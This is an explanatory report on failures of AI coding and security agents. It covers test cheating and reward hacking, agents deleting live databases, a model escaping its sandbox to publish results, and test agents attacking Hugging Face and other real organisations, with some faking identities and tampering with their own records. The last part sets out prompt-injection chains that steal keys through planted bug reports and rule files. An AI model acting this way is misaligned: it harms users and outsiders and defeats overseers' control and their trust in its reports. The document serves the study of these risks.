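Attackers don't seem to be exploiting invented package names widely yet. People registered about 1% of the names within six months. Churilov had accidentally left his list public then, but people were no more likely to register the published names than the unpublished ones. Between 2% and 3.4% of all answers contained an invented name, so if every name were equally common, only about three answers in 10,000 would name a package that someone registered within six months. Many of those registrations may be harmless. The real risk could be higher because attackers would choose the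 names that models repeat most. At least 23 of the suggested names had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, and someone registered another for a package containing malware after Churilov's runs.

Churilov tested single answers, but an agent can check its suggestions. The security company TrendAI reports that coding agents with web search invent fewer packages than models on their own. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist also gets an error and can choose another. But once an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds. An agent with permission to install software may then run the malicious code before anyone has read the package's name.

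### Passing tests by cheating

Reward hacking means passing a test in a way its designers did not intend. A coding agent can do this by editing the test or by special-casing, which means writing code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. Suppose a test checks that a tax function returns 20 for an income of 100. A function hard-coded to return 20 for that income will pass, even if it returns wrong answers for every other income.

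Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by coding agents in *ImpossibleBench*. They took ordinary coding problems and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a second test that conflicted with the first. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

On tasks from the real software projects in SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short, self-contained programming problems with one altered answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, despite the instruction not to. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as counting how often a test had called a function and changing the answer accordingly.

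Small changes to the set-up could greatly reduce cheating. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to implement the function and pass the tests, but 1% of the time when told to stop and report a faulty test. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, giving GPT-5 a way to ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still special-case them. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

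Agents probably cheat less in normal work than on impossible tasks, because normal work usually has an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much lower rates of cheating, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer benchmarks try to catch cheating on realistic jobs. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build complete programs and compares their scores on visible and hidden tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding environments to detect automatically when an agent uses one.

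### How cheating obscured one model's ability

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

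| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. Scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

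METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. But some of those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found.

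A coding agent's tests become weaker evidence just when the job gets too big for the user to check by hand. Tests that the agent can't see or edit are more trustworthy.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Human review is the usual answer to these problems, but the flaws are small and the changes are getting larger. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the average fix for a vulnerability involved 31 lines, while the largest type of task required about 4,120 lines on average. In tasks of that size, a reviewer would have to find a fault in less than 1% of the new code, and often the fault is a missing check rather than a visible error.

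In the company study described earlier, review also seemed to weaken as output grew. That would be a problem even if agents wrote code as securely as people do. Suppose a team produces 100 changes a month, ten of them with a security flaw, and its reviewers catch half of the flaws, so five reach users. If the team doubles its output but the reviewers can still examine only 100 changes properly, they see about ten of the 20 flaws and catch five. The other 15 reach users, three times as many as before.

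Companies increasingly use a second model as a reviewer. Wu and colleagues think this could help because different models avoid different flaws. At least one of the six models they tested wrote working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. The 44% is a best case, since a reviewer would also have to recognise which version was secure. For the other 56%, none of the six wrote a secure solution without a reminder.

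## Why do coding agents delete data and damage live systems?

Since 2025, several developers have reported that coding agents wiped live databases or thousands of files during routine work, with no attacker involved. A command takes effect as soon as the scaffold runs it, whereas insecure code does no harm until someone exploits it, and a reviewer may catch it first.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

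The agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Deleting the volume required a credential, so the agent searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also gave access to everything else in the account.

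The agent then sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. This erased the volume's live data and its backups, which were stored in the same place. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

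Railway confirms the main technical facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which reports that the agent found a token on the user's machine with access to the whole account. Deleting a volume through Railway's website started a 48-hour waiting period, but a deletion request sent directly by software took effect at once. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the nine seconds. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

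Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be, while Abdelwahab lists some that work only in one workspace, project or environment. These limit where a token works, and the only option he describes with finer control over what it can do is a login system for other companies' apps. A narrower token created to manage the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live volume.

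Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the three months of data since the last backup as permanently lost, and Techzine also reports that the company couldn't fully recover it. Later accounts contradict both. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and he explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

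Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane. But Crane says he publicly alerted the executive within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer about recovery 30 hours later.

### Why the "confession" isn't evidence of a motive

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, had checked nothing, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane presents the reply as the agent going on the record about its failures, and many headlines called it a confession.

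The model generated this text from its context, like any other output. By then, the context would have included the rules, the agent's actions, their results and Crane's question. A model can often describe such a history accurately, but the history doesn't show why the model made each choice. At most, it contains reasoning that the model wrote before acting, which may be incomplete. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, and "I broke the rules" is plausible whether or not the rules influenced the deletion.

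Some of the reply can be checked. Anyone with the logs could see whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, but they couldn't confirm that it had "guessed" anything. The reply also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that records a project's history, but that rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company.

An incident in July 2025 gives a stronger reason for doubt. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he asked whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, the agent agreed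 that it had, but his question already contained most of that answer. The agent later added that it had "panicked" and, when prompted to rate the catastrophe, gave it 95 out of 100 without measuring anything.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. In a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin reported that the restoration had worked. The agent was wrong about something Lemkin could test, so there is little reason to trust its account of its motives, which he couldn't test. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

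### Similar accidents

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a July 2026 incident based on a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran a tool that needs a scratch database and wipes it before starting work, but gave the tool the live database. The tool reset all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site.

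Another developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. The first ten went well. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case the originals. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent had written a clean-up script designed not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The script didn't guard against junctions, so it followed them to the originals and deleted the files it found there.

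In 103 seconds, the script deleted 7,332 files it was meant to delete and 48,218 it wasn't. It also destroyed the local history the developer could have used to restore the files. This account also comes from Reddit, and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* notes that the post has since disappeared.

Other users report even larger losses. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that Google's coding agent, Antigravity, wiped a user's entire D: drive. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to remove unneeded files from one project folder and losing about 700 GB.

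OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods and that published its results against instructions. During a test on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub, and got around the sandbox's restrictions to open a public one. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Because of this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access with new safeguards.

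### Four causes

The table sorts the five best-described cases by cause.

| Case | Wrong belief about the environment | Access | Instruction not followed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Possibly took the live volume for a test one | Token for the whole account | Project rules, by the agent's own account | Full, according to Railway |
| Replit | Unclear | Live database, from a development tool | Freeze on all changes | Restoration worked |
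| Claude Opus 5 | Treated the live database as a scratch one | Live database, granted by the developer | None reported | Partial |
| 48,218 files | Missed that the folders were links | Permission to delete the originals | "Leave the originals alone" | Local history lost |
| OpenAI | None reported | A flaw in the sandbox | Post only to Slack | Impossible once others had read it |

Clearing out an old test folder or giving a tool a scratch database to wipe is sensible, but either can destroy important data if the agent is wrong about which folder or database it has. Firmer instructions may not prevent such mistakes. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files had already been told to spare the originals, but its script failed to identify them.

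The Replit and OpenAI cases look more like failures to follow instructions. Lemkin had only told the agent about the freeze, and it could still change the database. OpenAI's model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models' recall of instructions got worse during long runs, but it doesn't say this caused the GitHub post.

Any agent that deletes live data must have had access to it, so the important question is whether its job required that access. The PocketOS task concerned a test copy, and Replit's chief executive said that an agent in development should never have been able to delete live data. The job did require access in the Claude Opus 5 case, because the developer wanted the agent to work on the live database.

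Backups largely determine how much harm a deletion does, though they don't prevent it or cover every kind of loss. A reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* distinguishes the PocketOS case, where a snapshot could restore a deleted volume, from one where a customer had erased data inside a database that was still running.

### Ordinary mistakes or a new risk?

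Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made nearly the same mistake. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one with the live data. The post doesn't mention an agent. The customer used the same type of request as in the PocketOS case, which took effect immediately. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

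This supports the view that these are ordinary operations failures. Broad credentials, immediate deletions and backups stored beside the original data are dangerous whether a person or an agent is running the commands. Crane blames Railway's design at least as much as the agent.

Abdelwahab argues that agents still differ from people because they act faster, stick less closely to what the user asked for, and often don't grasp that a live system matters more than a test copy. He also says that agents tend to carry on after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent. The last claim also doesn't fit all the cases, since both the Claude Opus 5 agent and the one that deleted the 48,218 files reported the damage to their users without being asked.

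The clean-up script, though, deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to stop it in time to save much. The PocketOS agent also looked for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. A careless engineer might do that too, but an employer can train or dismiss an engineer, and most engineers would hesitate before deleting something they didn't understand.

OpenAI's case is the hardest to explain as an ordinary operations failure. Earlier models gave up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked them, but the newer one kept trying for an hour until it found a way through. A restriction that stopped one model may fail against a more persistent one under the same settings. The deletions can be explained without that persistence, since weak safeguards account for most of the damage and the agents took additional actions that nobody had requested.

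### How often does this happen?

There is no reliable figure for how often these incidents happen. Most of these cases became public because a user posted about them, and dramatic stories spread furthest. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while antjanlaban's got one reply. Press coverage may therefore exaggerate the share of such accidents that involve agents, although companies also have good reasons to keep their own accidents quiet.

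Incident databases can omit that lost data was later recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back.

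To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many times agents could have caused such damage, and they don't. Anthropic's study of its customers' tool calls, described earlier, classed 0.8% as irreversible. If one in 10,000 of those were a serious mistake, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be one accident for every 1.25 million tool calls, and Anthropic's sample alone contained nearly a million.

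## Why have security agents attacked systems outside their tests?

A security agent's job is to break into systems, so a mistake about which systems are in scope can turn a test into a real attack. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI disclosed incidents in which agents under test had acted against real organisations or people.

Attacks outside a test have two main explanations. Someone may have connected the test to the internet by mistake, so that the agent mistook real targets for simulated ones. Or the agent may have pursued its goal despite signs that a target was real or forbidden. Careful set-up would prevent the mistaken attacks, but an agent that ignores such signs may also try to escape a well-isolated test.

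The evidence here is better than for the deletions in the previous section, because investigators could read what the models wrote before they acted. The PocketOS agent explained itself only afterwards. The written reasoning may be incomplete, but if a model writes that a target is out of scope and then attacks it, ignorance of the scope can't explain the attack.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag. The instructions allowed each agent to use only that vulnerability. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but all the agents could install software from the same internal server. They found a way to leave messages for each other there, and they got past the network restrictions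 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the server.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent at OpenAI. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on it when the attack took off joined in.

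The incident began with tasks that could not be solved without cheating. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's set-up didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

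According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access across several groups of machines within 13 hours of taking control of their first process. They also broke into an application hosted by another company's customer and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

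Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about its own systems, and connected the alert to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but let the test continue. A week later the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were passing messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that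 some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the managers in charge of incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages.

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and saw none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings contradict early press coverage such as a July report in Fortune (2026), which said the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was only completing a task.

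Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. A handful considered reporting the activity to a human, but none tried to. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

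The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, although it had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. That bias would make the agents look better than they were, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that the agents knew they were out of scope.

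The other 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and collaborate with other agents. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and earned a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. OpenAI calls the attack the result of a rare combination of events, but at least one contributing factor was behaviour the model had learned earlier.

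### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

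The most serious case involved four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's invented company had the same name as a real website. The agent had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the agent eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

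Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its simulated company telling staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the PyPI registry, much as slopsquatters do with invented names. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. To get one, it tried to obtain a phone number, and even to raise money for the number, before finding an email provider that would accept it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

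Early in this run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. It never revised that conclusion, and when real scanners installed the package, it treated them as participants in the exercise.

In the third case, an internal research model also couldn't reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

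The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. The two organisations it had reached before publishing had not noticed the incidents. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but nobody had traced it to a test.

### Meta, Google and a badly chosen name

Several disclosures may describe the same faulty test. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the exercise whose invented company name matched a real website's asked a model to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. The instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Irregular normally checks that invented names don't belong to real companies or websites, but it missed this little-known site. Models from several customers attacked the real site in a handful of runs. One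 also accessed another site with a similar name, where it obtained publicly posted credentials.

Irregular says the later disclosures by its customers concern this same problem. Willison, who keeps a list of accidental cyberattacks by AI, notes that Meta is one of the companies that have disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta's disclosure is therefore probably not independent evidence that such behaviour is widespread. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in an Irregular test in May. Irregular describes only one real target and one detour, so its account doesn't obviously cover all three companies.

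Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That seems right about capability, but weak security doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was live, whereas Anthropic's research model stopped.

The incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools flag legitimate actions as well as illegitimate ones. Such rare incidents still become likely when companies run many simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 simulations would be about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63).

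### AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of it.

AISI ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

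In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found that no harm resulted, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

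The activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents in real time. In the ARTEMIS test, by contrast, a researcher watched every session.

AISI's 8.2% rate isn't comparable to the rate in Anthropic's review, though it is about 1,900 times as high. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed ones, and gave every agent internet access. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a huge range of tests. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The incident was an accident in a test built to measure something else, so the rates by model are only rough.

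AISI has since measured such behaviour in a full simulation. In results reported in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were out of scope. Because these figures count only completed attacks, the newer model could have scored higher because it is more capable, even if it is no more willing to leave its scope.

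### Which explanation fits?

The table compares the five cases for which there is a detailed account of what the agents did.

| Case | Internet access | Sign that the target was real or forbidden | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Instructions allowed only one method, and agents wrote that the attack was out of scope | Most carried on |
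| Opus 4.7 | Left on by mistake | It recognised live systems | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5's package | Left on by mistake | It had to open real accounts, and noted that the attack would be wrong on the real internet | Decided it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Anthropic's research model | Left on by mistake | The machine belonged to an unrelated cloud account | Stopped |
| AISI, most serious case | On by design | A member of the public challenged its code | Disguised its earlier activity |

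Only the case of Anthropic's research model fits the mistaken-target explanation from start to finish. The model attacked while treating the targets as simulated in its reasoning, and stopped when the evidence changed. Even so, scanning 9,000 machines to find a substitute target was a poor way to do the exercise.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of agents pursuing their goal regardless of a test's limits. The agents had to break through the test's isolation before they could attack anyone, because OpenAI hadn't accidentally connected the test to the internet. Their own reasoning classed the attack as out of scope, so we can explain why they continued without assuming they believed it was a simulation.

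Opus 4.7 started with a false belief and kept going after losing the main evidence for it. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to a failure of test set-up than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). That is a fair description of the first stage of each attack, since Anthropic's prompt had given the model false information. But a correct prompt would probably have prevented the break-in without changing what Opus 4.7 does when it discovers that a target is real.

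Mythos 5's package is harder to classify. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a real-looking website is weak evidence of a real target when a model has been told it is offline. However, the model had identified exactly why the attack might be wrong and dismissed the possibility on flimsy grounds. A cautious tester who was unsure would have stopped, because wrongly abandoning an exercise does far less harm than attacking strangers. Anthropic says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

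A wrong connection doesn't explain AISI's case, but the agent didn't clearly defy its instructions either. They didn't forbid using the internet against others or deceiving anyone. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. The agent disguised its activity, but it might also have done so if it thought it was playing an attacker in a simulation.

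The Meta and Google cases both began in tests run by Irregular, which says that models in its tests mostly mistook real systems for simulated ones. The number of companies that Gemini and Meta's model each reached matters less than whether either model had any sign that its targets were real.

In most of these cases, the intended route was blocked or looked blocked. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their simulated targets, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it. Impossible tasks also led coding agents to cheat in ImpossibleBench. But removing impossible tasks wouldn't prevent every case, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

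Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. Of the three models in Anthropic's report, only the most recent stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison, and a single run can't show a trend. AISI's simulated results suggest the opposite for OpenAI's models, though they may partly reflect the newer models' greater skill.

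### What the missing safeguards mean for ordinary products

All three organisations had turned off some safeguards, mainly classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, to see what the models could do. They had not removed the models' safety training. Anthropic says its models had received this training, and Wijk and colleagues say neither OpenAI model was a version trained only to be helpful. Safety training alone therefore didn't keep these agents within scope.

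Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the scaffold and instructions of the commercial version of Codex. OpenAI also replayed a set of the Hugging Face runs through Codex's automatic reviewer, which flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

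These results suggest that a repeat by an ordinary coding agent is much less likely, but they are OpenAI's own. The risk that remains after a hundredfold reduction also depends on the starting rate and on how many agents are running. As a hypothetical example, if 1 in 100 unprotected runs went out of scope, 1 in 10,000 protected runs still would, or 100 in every million.

Replaying old runs also can't show what an agent would try after the reviewer stopped it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model trained to be persistent, so some might have looked for an action that the reviewer didn't flag. A live test in which the reviewer blocked actions would be more informative.

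The reassurance is weaker for penetration-testing products than for ordinary coding tools. OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe, but a company that sells penetration tests needs a model that will do such work. Its agents may therefore run under conditions closer to those in the tests, on networks where every target is real. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but most of these incidents went unnoticed until someone searched the logs or an alarm went off elsewhere. Few companies that use such agents are likely to have searched their logs as thoroughly as Anthropic did.

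## How can an outsider take control of an agent?

An outsider can take control of an agent by writing instructions where the agent will read them. This is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require a password or access to the user's computer. No outsider controlled the agents that deleted databases or attacked real companies.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The user's request, the scaffold's rules and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text in a single context. The scaffold labels each part, and developers train models to give more weight to the user's words than to text that a tool returns. But the model learns this ranking only from examples, and nothing in the basic agent loop enforces it. If a web page contains a convincing instruction, the model may act on it as though the user had typed it.

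The insecure search box described earlier has a similar weakness, but programmers can remove it by sending the customer's words separately from the command. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, argues that nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models, because their ability to follow ordinary language also makes them useful. An agent also often has to act on what it reads. If a project's documentation explains how to run the tests, an agent that ignored every instruction in a file couldn't run them.

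### From a bug report to a stolen key

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed because they were still reporting flaws to the vendors. One of their attacks begins with a bug report that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks the agent to fetch the project's issues, the report's text enters the agent's context.

The model follows the planted text and outputs a call to read a settings file outside the project, where the user keeps a key for a paid service. This agent reads such files without asking the user, so the key enters the context. The model then outputs a diagram containing a picture from the attacker's server, with the key written into the picture's address. When the product draws the diagram, it requests the picture, which sends the key to the attacker. Each step uses a normal feature of the product.

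The theft requires text from a stranger, access to a secret and a way to send data out. It fails if the agent can't open the settings file that holds the key, or if the product doesn't load the outside pictures that would send the key out. Meta's "Rule of Two", which Maloyan and Namiot recommend, therefore gives an agent at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. Two can still be enough for some kinds of harm, since an agent with no secrets could delete a project's files on a stranger's instructions.

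This rule is hard to apply to coding agents because they read other people's code, often run on a machine that holds the developer's credentials, and may need the network to install packages.

### Where the planted text comes from

The possible entry points depend on what the agent has to read to do its job.

| Kind of agent | Where an attacker can plant text | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
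| Coding agent | Code, file names and rule files in a repository | A project or component that the user downloads |
| Coding agent | Issues and pull requests | An account on the code-hosting site |
| Coding agent | Descriptions of the tools in an extension | A user who installs the extension |
| Research agent | Web pages, and emails or shared documents if the user connects them | A web page, or the user's email address |
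| Security agent | The code, documents and responses of the system under test | Control over part of that system |

Rule files contain a project's standing instructions for agents, such as its preferred coding style. They are especially useful to attackers because the scaffold adds them to every request. All eight agents in *Takedown* accepted instructions from rule files, and only one showed the user that it had done so. Three of the agents also listed the names of a project's files in every prompt. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in a file's name, deep inside a component that a harmless project uses, and the agent would receive it even if the user never opened the file.

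Extensions create another risk, because the user may not know what an extension's tools can do. Lee and colleagues checked ten popular VS Code extensions that offer tools to agents and found that seven let an agent use those tools without the user's approval. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) also lists connected services as one way hidden instructions become actions on a developer's machine.

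A research agent can reduce its exposure by reading only trusted sites, though its reports would be worse. A security agent has less choice, because its job is to examine systems that may be hostile or already under an attacker's control.

### How often do the attacks work?

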